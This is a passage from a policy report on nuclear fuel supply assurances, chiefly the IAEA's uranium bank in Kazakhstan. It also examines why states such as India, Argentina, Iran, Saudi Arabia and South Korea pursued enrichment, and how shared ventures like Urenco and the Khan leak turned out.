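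The country pays the full cost of restocking the bank before delivery, and the IAEA uses the money to buy replacement uranium. Nuclear Engineering International's report on the Board's decision described the price as the market price at the time of supply. The two amounts could differ if prices rise before the IAEA buys the replacement, and charging the restocking cost puts that risk on the customer. In either case, the bank guarantees access to uranium but does not protect anyone from high prices, which are likely in a crisis.

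Once the country has paid, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders and they leave by train. The customer takes ownership at the plant, along with responsibility for transport and liability for accidents. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the rail route to the nearest suitable port, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres long. In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom under which Russia may not interfere with the cargo or tax it. But Rosatom is also the largest enrichment company, so a customer it had cut off could end up relying on it to deliver the replacement. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China, which offers a way around Russia.

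Even then the country does not have reactor fuel. The cylinders contain uranium hexafluoride, which a plant has to convert chemically into uranium oxide. A factory then presses the oxide powder into pellets, loads them into metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The bank stores hexafluoride because nearly all reactors can use fuel made from it, whereas assemblies have to fit a particular reactor design.

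Some supporters and early critics of the bank wanted it to offer fuel fabrication too. Others replied that stocking finished fuel for every reactor type would be far more expensive. Rauf answered that fabrication, unlike enrichment, is not a proliferation risk and could come later. This is reasonable for arms control, but it leaves a serious gap for the customer. If the company that makes a country's fuel assemblies has stopped deliveries, uranium from the bank does not help until another company can make them.

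### The Russian, American and British assurances

Three governments have assurances of their own. The table compares them with the IAEA bank.

| Assurance | Stock | Who approves a release | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | IAEA Director General | Full cost of restocking |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes | IAEA Director General | Market spot price |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes as planned in 2011 | US Secretary of Energy, with State Department agreement for foreign use | Based on market indices |
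| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | None | No release, only a promise not to block exports | Set by the commercial contract |

The Russian reserve is the most similar to the IAEA bank. It is separate from the jointly owned enrichment company at Angarsk. The IAEA valued the stock at roughly $250 million when the reserve was being set up. Russia pays for its upkeep, and money from any sale goes towards replacing the uranium. The Board does not have to authorise each sale, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, and Russia has given the IAEA advance authority to transfer the uranium to customers. But Russia has to deliver the stock from Siberia to St Petersburg before the IAEA can hand it over. The reserve is therefore a good backup if a Western supplier cuts off a customer, but a doubtful one if Russia does.

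The American reserve began as 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, which the Department of Energy diluted to make about 290 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. It kept about 230 tonnes and used the rest to pay for the processing. The department opened the reserve to requests in August 2011 with a notice in the Federal Register (2011). Foreign customers have to apply through their American supplier, which must show that the market cannot meet the need and obtain an export licence. The customer's country also needs "good nonproliferation credentials", which the notice does not define. The proceeds go to the US Treasury, so a sale does not automatically pay for new stock.

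Congress has since directed the reserve more towards American needs. The Nuclear Fuel Security Act of 2023, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the department to merge the reserve with a separate uranium reserve, refill it and expand it. The uranium must come from the United States or, if that is not feasible, from an ally or partner. Foreign customers remain eligible, but most of the law is about rebuilding the domestic fuel industry.

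The British assurance does not include a uranium reserve. Britain proposed that a supplier government, a customer government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary commercial contract. Under the model text in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), the supplier government promises not to revoke the export licence unless its international obligations or its published export standards require it to. This would stop the government from inventing a new demand halfway through a contract, but might not stop it from publishing stricter standards. The promise lasts for up to three years. The Board approved the plan in March 2011 by 26 votes to none, with eight abstentions, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011).

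All three assurances still formally exist. The IAEA lists them in its overview of the Kazakh bank but does not name a customer for any of them.

### Has anyone used the bank?

Spokespeople for the Ulba plant said that nobody had requested uranium from the reserve since it became operational in December 2019, according to an undated Astana Times article, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. No request has been announced since. A withdrawal would be hard to keep secret, because the Director General would have to inform the Board and the agency would have to buy more uranium.

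Ukraine has faced a supply disruption in that time. Its reactors are Soviet designs, and it long depended on Russia for their fuel. Russian forces have held six of Ukraine's 15 reactors, at Zaporizhzhia, since March 2022. Ukraine replaced its Russian fuel through commercial contracts. *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes most of them. Westinghouse's Swedish subsidiary makes the fuel assemblies. Urenco, which has worked with the Ukrainian nuclear company Energoatom since 2009, agreed in November 2023 to supply enriched uranium until 2035. Canada's Cameco provides uranium for Urenco to enrich.

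Ukraine needed credit from other governments. In 2024 Energoatom borrowed €181 million from Deutsche Bank and Barclays, with a guarantee from UK Export Finance, the British government's export credit agency. In June 2026 Britain agreed to guarantee another loan, of £210 million, for two more years of enriched uranium. Britain had a commercial interest in the deal because more than a third of the uranium content was to come from Urenco's plant in north-west England.

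The IAEA bank could not have helped Ukraine much. Ukraine was ineligible because it could buy fuel from other sellers. Even if it had qualified, it would have had to pay in full before delivery, and it was short of money. The bank's stock of three reloads would have lasted only four months, since Ukraine's nine reactors would each take one reload a year. Ukraine also still needed a company that could make assemblies for Soviet-designed reactors. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance would not have solved the payment problem either, because it is only a promise not to block exports.

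### Insurance, or a solution to a problem countries didn't have?

The bank's supporters always expected it to be idle most of the time. A 2010 memo by the IAEA's secretariat described it as "designed to be used rarely", and Laura Holgate, who worked on the proposal at NTI, said, "No one loses if the LEU is not used." The main benefit of deposit insurance is that savers don't rush to withdraw their money, so a year without claims doesn't mean that it has failed. The fuel bank would likewise have done its job if a country felt secure enough to buy fuel abroad and never built an enrichment plant.

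There is no public evidence that the bank changed any country's plans, although it could have reassured a government that never said so. The United Arab Emirates seems the most likely exception, since it has ruled out enrichment and helped to pay for the bank. But its ambassador told NTI that the contribution fitted a policy of relying on the international fuel market, which suggests that the policy was a reason to support the bank rather than a result of it.

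There is a stronger case that few countries had the problem the bank solves. Britain acknowledged in its own proposal that the fuel market was working "effectively and efficiently". The four big enrichment companies are based in Russia, China and Western Europe, so a country that falls out with one group of governments can usually turn to another. A country would need the bank only if all four companies refused to supply it while it was still in good standing with the IAEA. Very few countries are likely to be in that position, though it is possible.

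This could change if the market splits along political lines. The United States banned imports of Russian LEU in 2024, with waivers available until the end of 2027, and GAO warns that American supply could then fall short. Buyers who refuse to deal with Russia will compete for the capacity of fewer companies, and a small country with one or two reactors might struggle to find a seller. An American official told Horner that the bank was aimed at countries whose programmes were "just starting out". But such a shortage would be at least partly commercial, and it isn't clear that the bank's rules would allow a release.

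On the evidence so far, the bank looks like cheap insurance against an unlikely supply failure, but probably not a reason for any country to give up enrichment. It cost about $150 million, most of which the IAEA still holds as uranium it could sell. That is a small price even if the bank helps only one country in several decades. The case for it as a non-proliferation measure is weaker, because it works only if governments want their own enrichment plants mainly out of fear that their fuel supply will fail.

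## Why did states refuse to give up enrichment?

A fuel bank can directly address only one motive for enrichment, the fear of losing fuel supply, and that doesn't seem to have been the main motive for most governments that built enrichment plants. Governments also defended enrichment as a legal right and resented being permanently divided into suppliers and customers. Some hoped to sell fuel, some wanted prestige, and some wanted the option of building a bomb, though they rarely admitted it. Most had several of these motives.

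A supplier's cut-off is a plausible motive for enrichment if the government started enriching only after the cut-off and had a reactor that needed the fuel. Otherwise, the cut-off was more likely a justification.

### The argument over Article IV

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has been the main defender of a right to enrich. RFE/RL reported that its foreign ministers, meeting in Malaysia in 2006, emphasised the right of all states to nuclear technology "without any discrimination". In 2008 the movement supported Iran's programme in a statement to the IAEA's Board. According to IRNA's *NAM backs Iran's peaceful nuclear activities* (2008), the movement said that no one may obstruct the peaceful use of nuclear energy. IRNA is Iran's state news agency, so its summary may favour Iran, but the movement's own documents take a similar position.

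In a working paper for the 2015 NPT review conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties claimed that every party has a "sovereign right to define its national energy and fuel-cycle policies", including "a full national nuclear fuel cycle". The treaty does not explicitly grant that much, because the amendments that would have named fuel-cycle technology failed.

The group's political argument is stronger than its textual one. On 4 May 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) told the latest review conference that peaceful use was integral to the treaty's "grand bargain". Its members had already given up nuclear weapons, and they saw the demand that they also give up enrichment as a second concession for the same benefit. In a working paper for that conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties similarly objected to stricter inspections, arguing that additional safeguards measures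 must not "undermine, condition or in any way negatively affect" the rights of countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons. It also wanted suppliers to insist on comprehensive safeguards before cooperating with countries outside the treaty. This was presumably aimed at the exemption that suppliers gave India in 2008, which let it buy reactors and fuel although it had never joined the NPT.

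Suppliers mostly reply that a right to enrich does not oblige anyone to help. The 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules, discourage sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 2011 their nonbinding guidelines have also made the Additional Protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition of such sales, according to an FAQ by the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against proliferation. American practice was strict long before these guidelines. According to a mid-1970s policy paper in the Ford Library, the United States had shared classified enrichment technology with only one country, the United Kingdom, under an arrangement that had since ended.

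A government's freedom to build an enrichment plant doesn't entitle it to other countries' centrifuges, and the treaty supports that freedom much better than it supports such a claim. But Article IV also promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, which is hard to square with an export ban on the most important technology in the fuel cycle.

The legal right to enrich, under Article IV of the NPT, is a poor explanation of which countries did so. About 190 countries have joined the treaty, and no more than about 15 of them have ever enriched uranium. India, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were all outside the treaty when they started, so they can't have been exercising a right under it. Article IV better explains why so many countries with no plans to enrich objected to the renunciation clauses. They lost nothing by defending a right they might want later.

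### Tarapur

India has the best-documented complaint about a broken fuel contract. American companies helped build two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, under a 1963 agreement. According to ThePrint, the United States committed to supplying fuel for the reactors for 30 years, until 1993.

The dispute over American fuel started with India's nuclear test in May 1974. The plutonium had not come from Tarapur, but *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* (Sarkar, 2019) recounts that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American-supplied material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then made American fuel conditional on full safeguards. Carter hoped that India's new prime minister, Morarji Desai, would agree to them, but he did not.

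In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, refused to license two shipments of uranium to India. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Commissioner Joseph Hendrie said that the law left no other choice, but that he would have approved the exports if he had been free to weigh foreign policy. Richard Kennedy, who also voted to refuse, warned in a written statement that denials could drive customers to other suppliers or to building plants of their own. Victor Gilinsky thought the fuel should not be exported. President Carter overrode the commission and telephoned half a dozen senators to save the sale of about 38 tonnes of uranium. The Senate allowed the sale, but only one of the two shipments had reached India by 1982.

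The dispute reduced Tarapur's output well before the fuel could run out. The State Department reported that India was loading less fresh fuel than the reactors needed for full output, largely because it was unsure of getting more, and that power had fallen to about 70% of the design level. An NRC official pointed out that storage for spent fuel was also short. The NRC's staff found that India still had about 18 months of fuel beyond what its fuel factory needed to keep running.

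In October 1982, India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). American officials had answered that Congress would not accept this, and in July they had suggested that France take over as supplier on the 1963 terms. France seemed willing and had no objection to India reprocessing the spent fuel, but it then asked for some kind of safeguards after 1993. India rejected this condition, though the two governments were still discussing it when Rao spoke. Piloo Mody, an opposition member, called it "somewhat childish" to keep insisting on a contract the Americans plainly would not honour, and urged the government to arrange a domestic supply.

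France took over, supplying about 50,000 SWU a year according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, and China and Russia later provided fuel too. India did develop enrichment in the 1980s, but on a small scale and mainly for a naval reactor. Most of its power stations use natural uranium, a choice it made before 1974. The bomb test also caused the cut-off, rather than the reverse. Tarapur is therefore good evidence that a supplier can change the terms of a long contract for political reasons, but poor evidence that such changes lead states to develop enrichment.

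### Brazil, Argentina and South Africa

Other customers had reason to doubt American supply because the United States had run out of enrichment capacity. By the summer of 1974 it had contracts to enrich uranium for reactors totalling 323,000 megawatts, an official later told the NRC. Its three plants could handle no more, even after planned improvements, so it stopped taking orders. Some customers had received only conditional contracts, which GAO reviewed in March 1975. According to a 1979 memo to the NRC, the United States had taken no new contracts for five years and was losing foreign customers.

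Brazil held conditional contracts for its next two reactors. On 27 June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany, worth around 12 billion Deutschmarks, for eight nuclear power stations over 15 years, together with enrichment plants and training in the whole fuel cycle. Both sides had commercial reasons for the deal. According to Gall (1976), it meant work for some 300 German firms and 13,000 secure jobs at the reactor builder KWU, and Brazil hoped eventually to export nuclear fuel and equipment. The Ford and Carter administrations tried to stop this kind of trade but only partly succeeded, according to *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar, 2018).

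The timing suggests that the closed order book helped push Brazil towards Germany, but Brazil had already tried to buy German centrifuges in the early 1950s, two decades before any American contract became doubtful. The process it bought in 1975, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, never became commercial. Brazil's working plants came from a secret centrifuge programme run by its navy, which wanted a nuclear submarine. After 1978 the United States also withheld fuel for Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, but Brazil bought it from Urenco instead.

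Brazil's programme also included a weapons option. Brazil renounced a secret nuclear weapons programme after adopting a new constitution in 1988, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The navy kept enriching even after it suspended its submarine plans in 1996, so prestige and the navy's own investment in the technology look like better explanations than weapons or fuel.

Argentina provides the best evidence that denying a state fuel can lead it to pursue enrichment. It had chosen power reactors that run on natural uranium, partly to avoid depending on American enrichment, but it still needed enriched uranium for research reactors, including one it was building for Peru. The United States stopped supplying it under the 1978 Act. Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia the same year and announced it in November 1983, shortly before its military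 government left office. Officials cited the American cut-off as the reason, which is consistent with the timing and with Argentina's need for enriched uranium.

The secrecy counts somewhat against Argentina's account, because a government that only wanted research fuel had less to hide. But Argentina may have feared that suppliers would block the equipment if they knew. There is little evidence that it had decided to build a bomb. It did distrust the nuclear programme of its rival, Brazil, and an enrichment plant would have been useful in that rivalry even without an American embargo.

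South Africa had started much earlier. Its government announced its own enrichment process in July 1970 and began building a pilot plant the next year, while the United States was still supplying a South African research reactor. American supplies stopped in the mid-1970s, and the 1978 Act then blocked fuel for the two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town. At the Senate hearing on Tarapur, NRC chairman John Ahearne said South Africa's application had probably been waiting even longer than India's. By then the pilot plant was making highly enriched uranium for what became six bombs, which South Africa dismantled before it joined the NPT in 1991.

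The American embargo can't have caused South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, but it may well have caused the second, which could produce about 300,000 SWU a year. That was roughly the right size for Koeberg's two reactors, which would have needed about 260,000 SWU a year at 140,000 SWU per 1,000 megawatts. South Africa closed the plant in 1995, when it could buy enrichment abroad more cheaply. The embargo didn't stop the weapons programme, and it seems to have led South Africa to enrich reactor fuel as well, at considerable expense.

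### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran's grievance is different because Iran was a part-owner of an enrichment company. In 1974 the Shah's government agreed to lend $1 billion to France's atomic energy commission, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a French-led company building a large enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. The share entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output.

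After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. It later changed its mind and asked for the uranium. France refused, and the two governments disputed the loan and the contract until a settlement in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its share in Eurodif but had no right to the enriched uranium, and it never received any from the plant.

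Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that Iran must enrich for itself. It does show that a country can own part of a foreign plant without controlling it, so Iran's suspicion of later offers of a shared plant is understandable. But Eurodif was probably more a justification for Iran's enrichment than the reason for it. Iran was the first to break the arrangement, and it had no use for the fuel at the time. Its only power reactor, at Bushehr, did not start until 2011, with Russian fuel under a supply contract. Iran secretly began looking for centrifuge technology in the mid-1980s, during a war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons and had its own nuclear programme. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

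| Country | What suppliers withheld | Its own enrichment | Did denial cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | American fuel for Tarapur, from the late 1970s | Small plants from the 1980s, mainly for the navy | Probably not |
| Brazil | Firm American contracts in 1974, then fuel for Angra 1 | First sought centrifuges in the early 1950s | It affected the timing and the choice of partner |
| Argentina | American fuel for research reactors, 1978 | Secret plant begun in 1978 | Quite likely |
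| South Africa | American research fuel from the mid-1970s, then fuel for Koeberg | Process announced in 1970 | Not the pilot plant, but perhaps the second one |
| Iran | Uranium from Eurodif in the 1980s | Secret work from the mid-1980s | Probably not |

### Does a small plant pay?

Governments often present enrichment as a business. A common rule of thumb is that a national plant needs about ten large reactors to be worthwhile, which together would use 1.4 million SWU a year. A plant that size would still be small by industry standards. Urenco's four sites provide 17.9 million SWU a year, an average of about 4.5 million each, or enough for 32 large reactors. The threshold is imprecise because it depends on the price of enrichment and the cost of centrifuges, which is usually far higher for a country that has to develop its own than for Urenco.

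Brazil has two power reactors, which produce about 3% of its electricity according to World Nuclear News' *INB contracted to supply Angra fuel reloads*. Their combined capacity is about 2,000 megawatts, and they need around 280,000 SWU a year. If the world price is $150 per SWU, Brazil could buy all its enrichment for $42 million a year. A domestic plant could save at most that much, even if it cost nothing to run, so a $1 billion plant would take 24 years to pay for itself, before interest.

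Other countries enriched with even less commercial reason. South Africa had two power reactors and Iran one. Argentina's power reactors did not need enriched fuel when it built its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant. Pakistan began enriching in the 1970s with a single small power reactor that ran on natural uranium, and North Korea has no commercial power reactors. South Korea has more than 25 reactors and Ukraine 15, but neither has an enrichment plant, which suggests that the size of a country's fleet is not the main consideration.

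Exports could in principle make up for a small home market. The Netherlands has one power reactor and a large Urenco plant, but Urenco had advanced technology and customers in several countries. A newcomer would have to take business from four established sellers, at least some of which have government funding. An American official said in Seoul in October 2026 that Washington had put about $3 billion into enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). But buyers who now avoid Russia need new suppliers, so the commercial case for entering the market is better than when the IAEA's Board approved the fuel bank.

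An enrichment plant that loses money can still appeal to a government worried about its fuel supply. Enrichment is only about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so if a national plant charged twice the world price, the electricity would cost about 5% more. Many governments pay more than that for energy security. Profit therefore can't have been the main motive for most small enrichers, but that doesn't show their governments wanted bombs.

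### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet and plans to build two, of 1,400 megawatts each, but it has asked for enrichment throughout more than a decade of talks with Washington. In 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that the kingdom would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", from yellowcake to finished fuel, for its own use and for export. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi-US Nuclear Cooperation Anchors Kingdom’s Economic, Industrial Transformation* reports that the kingdom wants to use domestic uranium. But a joint survey by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, quoted by the Arms Control Association, described the known deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

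Saudi leaders have been unusually open about a weapons option. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". In 2023 he said of the same situation, "we have to get one", Arms Control Today reported. Official Saudi policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), is that the nuclear programme is only for peaceful purposes.

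The United States long insisted that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates had done, and accept the Additional Protocol. It dropped both conditions in the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026. In November 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though it was unclear whether he meant the final agreement or only a preliminary declaration. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership".

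Under the agreement, the two governments will spend two years studying whether a Saudi plant makes sense before any enrichment can start. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5%, and after another study to as much as 20%. American companies might build and run the plant as a "black box", and the United States would not hand over centrifuge designs. It has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in this form.

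An unfavourable study may delay a Saudi enrichment plant but not prevent one. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study goes against enrichment, the kingdom will be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner. The details may be in two confidential letters that the administration sent to Congress.

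Inspections under the agreement are also weaker than those under the Additional Protocol. The extra inspections apply only at sites where the two countries cooperate, and inspectors apparently get no new right to visit undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) argues that other countries will now ask for the same terms.

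Supporters of the deal answer that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will sell Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this. Neither country has done so yet, and Russia's Rosatom earns more by selling a reactor with a lifetime supply of fuel. But the argument has some force, because Pakistan, Iran and others got enrichment technology from abroad. A plant with American staff on site would be easier to monitor than a purely Saudi one, as long as the two governments stay on good terms. In a crisis, Saudi Arabia could seize the plant, and the planners of 1946 faced the same problem with international plants.

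The Trump administration sent its nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute on 3 December 2026, predicts that the agreement will come into force later in December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and could still obstruct it. Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, which would mean recognising Israel, although the text contains no such condition.

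De Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, points out that the administration signed the deal while pressing Iran to give up its enriched uranium. This probably did little to change the minds of governments that already believed the rules on enrichment depended on friendship with Washington.

### South Korea

South Korea has the strongest commercial case of any country now asking to enrich. Its reactors need about 3.6 million SWU a year, well above the rule of thumb for commercial viability. Its current agreement with Washington allows enrichment below 20% if a joint high-level commission approves, but the commission has not done so.

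In November 2025 South Korea and the United States published a joint fact sheet that promised a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. It also covered $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, lower tariffs and American support for nuclear-powered submarines. Formal talks opened in Seoul in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*) but have made no progress since. In July the foreign minister, Cho Hyun, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to speed them up, but a second round planned for that month had no date, IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio on* (2026) reported.

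According to Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held up the security talks, even though the parts of the deal are legally separate. Ji also expects the new Congress to make matters harder. If investment delays can stall a government's access to fuel technology, that government has some reason to worry about depending on the same partner for fuel.

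Much of the argument in Seoul, though, is about status. Four days after the Saudi deal became public, The Korea Times complained in its editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) that Washington was willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment while restricting an ally with a large nuclear industry. A larger fuel reserve would not resolve that complaint or American doubts about South Korea's intentions. Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reports that Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, warned in June that talk in South Korea of acquiring nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations.

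### Which motives a fuel bank can change

A fuel bank can reassure a government that fears a political cut-off and has no other strong reason to enrich. Argentina in 1978 comes closest, but it would not have qualified for the IAEA's bank because it lacked comprehensive safeguards. India, Brazil and South Africa also lacked them when the United States withheld their fuel. In terms of enrichment work, the bank's 90 tonnes would have supplied Tarapur for roughly 13 years, but India would not have qualified for any of it. Iran had comprehensive safeguards in the 1980s, but its dispute with Eurodif was over a contract, and it had no working reactor to fuel.

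The bank's exclusion of countries without full safeguards is partly deliberate. Suppliers cut these countries off to make them accept such safeguards, and the suppliers on the IAEA's Board would never have approved a bank that relieved that pressure. The bank therefore protects countries that have done what suppliers asked, which are the ones suppliers have had least reason to punish. The bank would help these countries if a supplier cut them off over an unrelated dispute, such as one about trade or investment.

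The bank's size also limits its usefulness to some of today's candidates. Its stock would last Saudi Arabia's two planned reactors about a year, a useful reserve, but South Korea's fleet would use it up in about six weeks.

The fuel bank does little to address states' other motives for keeping enrichment. It doesn't change the division between suppliers and customers, although it avoids writing that division into law because it doesn't require states to renounce enrichment. It offers no revenue to a country that wants to export fuel and no prestige to one that wants to master the technology. A jointly owned plant might do better on both. A government that wants the option to build weapons needs an enrichment plant, so even free fuel for life would not be a substitute.

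Some supporters of fuel assurances argue, with some justification, that a reliable supply takes away an excuse for enrichment from governments that want a bomb. Iran could no longer say that it enriched only because nobody would sell it fuel. But refusing the offer doesn't reveal much about a government's intentions. Brazil abstained on the fuel bank, kept its enrichment plants, and has not resumed its weapons programme. A rule that treated every refusal as a warning sign would have flagged Iran, but also many countries that simply disliked being told what they could build.

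## What happened where enrichment was shared or renounced?

Shared enrichment has worked well as a business, and at least one country has given up enrichment by law and received a large nuclear power programme. In both cases, the governments involved were already on good terms. The record with Iran is much worse, because it accepted Russian reactor fuel but kept enriching.

### Urenco's three owners

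In the 1960s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges. They agreed to combine their work in a treaty signed in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and founded Urenco the next year. Urenco says it has more than 50 customers in 20 countries. The British and Dutch governments each own a third. The energy companies E.ON and RWE split the German third equally, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*.

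The Treaty of Almelo, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), put a Joint Committee above the company, with one representative from each of the three governments. The committee's decisions must be unanimous, so each government can veto any transfer of centrifuge information outside the three countries, any licence to use it there, and any export of equipment or material, including enriched uranium. The committee also approves the sites of major plants.

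The three countries also get a stronger assurance of supply than the IAEA bank offers. Urenco must use its "best endeavours" to meet their orders, even if it has to build new capacity. If funding for that capacity falls short and the customer's country makes up the difference, Urenco must deliver.

The partners share the technology as well as the product. People from all three countries can see classified designs if their own government has cleared them at that level. In return, the governments may not use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. They also promise not to help any country without nuclear weapons, including Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. Urenco may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

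Urenco never required anyone to renounce enrichment. It gave two countries without nuclear weapons a large enrichment plant each, at Gronau and Almelo, and relies on mutual supervision and inspections for protection. Since 1981 any of the three governments has been free to leave on a year's notice. A government that left would still be bound by its promises on peaceful use and secrecy, but it would also still have a plant on its soil and people who know how to build centrifuges. None has left. West Germany and the Netherlands were NATO members under American nuclear protection, so they had much less reason to want a bomb than many of the countries that later schemes were meant for.

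### Plants the host may not copy

France wanted Urenco's centrifuges to replace Eurodif's old diffusion plant, which used a lot of electricity. The three governments would let France use the machines but not learn their design, so they separated making centrifuges from enriching uranium. Urenco's know-how moved to a new firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and the French company Areva (now Orano) own equally (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). ETC makes the centrifuges, and its two owners use them in competing enrichment businesses.

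The four governments set the rules in the Treaty of Cardiff, which is printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Owning shares in ETC gives no access to classified information. A committee of the four governments controls any transfer of the technology to other countries, again by unanimous decision. France had to put its new plant under IAEA safeguards, although the NPT does not generally require this of nuclear-weapon states. In exchange, Areva and Urenco are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need. The French plant reached full capacity at the end of 2016, according to the World Nuclear Association.

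This is black-box supply, in which the operator runs the machines but may not open them or see the drawings. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, is another example. McGoldrick (2011) writes in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* that no sensitive technology passes to the United States there.

The legal texts are less absolute. The 1992 agreement behind the New Mexico plant, reproduced in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), expressly permits the transfer of centrifuge technology, including know-how, so that the joint venture can build and run the plant. A later treaty, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), covers any further plants in the United States. It limits classified information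 to individuals whom their own authorities have cleared and one of the supervising agencies has approved. It also classifies the information embodied in a centrifuge, so access to the building doesn't entitle anyone to study the machine. In practice, then, the black box depends on clearances and contracts, because somebody could physically take the equipment apart.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) make this the normal way to export an established enrichment technology. Under them, suppliers should avoid handing over design and manufacturing knowledge, and should supply plants only on terms that "do not permit or enable replication". They should also seek a binding promise that the plant won't enrich above 20%.

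There is little evidence that black boxes work, because they have mostly gone to countries that could already enrich uranium. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology, as did China, which received Russian centrifuges on black-box terms. China has since developed its own centrifuges, and the World Nuclear Association expects its capacity to nearly double between 2022 and 2030, to 17 million SWU a year. There is no public proof that China copied the Russian machines, though years of running them probably helped it develop its own.

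A black box mainly helps prevent a secret second plant, since a host that can't make centrifuges can't easily build another plant. It does much less to stop the host from seizing the first one. An American-built plant in Saudi Arabia would be a much harder test than the plant in New Mexico, because Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons and might one day want them.

### How Khan got the design

The worst known leak of enrichment technology had already come from Urenco's centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm contracted to the Dutch side of the project. *The Khan Affair* (2021) summarises a British government file on the leak. Khan received secret documents to work on because of a misunderstanding about his clearance. He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, and took documents home, where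 he and his wife translated them in the evenings. He also visited the plant at Almelo, where staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

The other two governments should have had a say in this, because any access by a citizen of a fourth country needed the joint body's approval. A Dutch security officer never informed that body and later had to retire. The same file suggests that Khan may not have come to the Netherlands to spy. India's nuclear test in May 1974 gave him a reason to use what he had already seen.

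The Dutch authorities had several chances to stop Khan. Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005), and FDO moved Khan off enrichment work that October. He left for Pakistan at the end of the year. Dawn reported that Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him.

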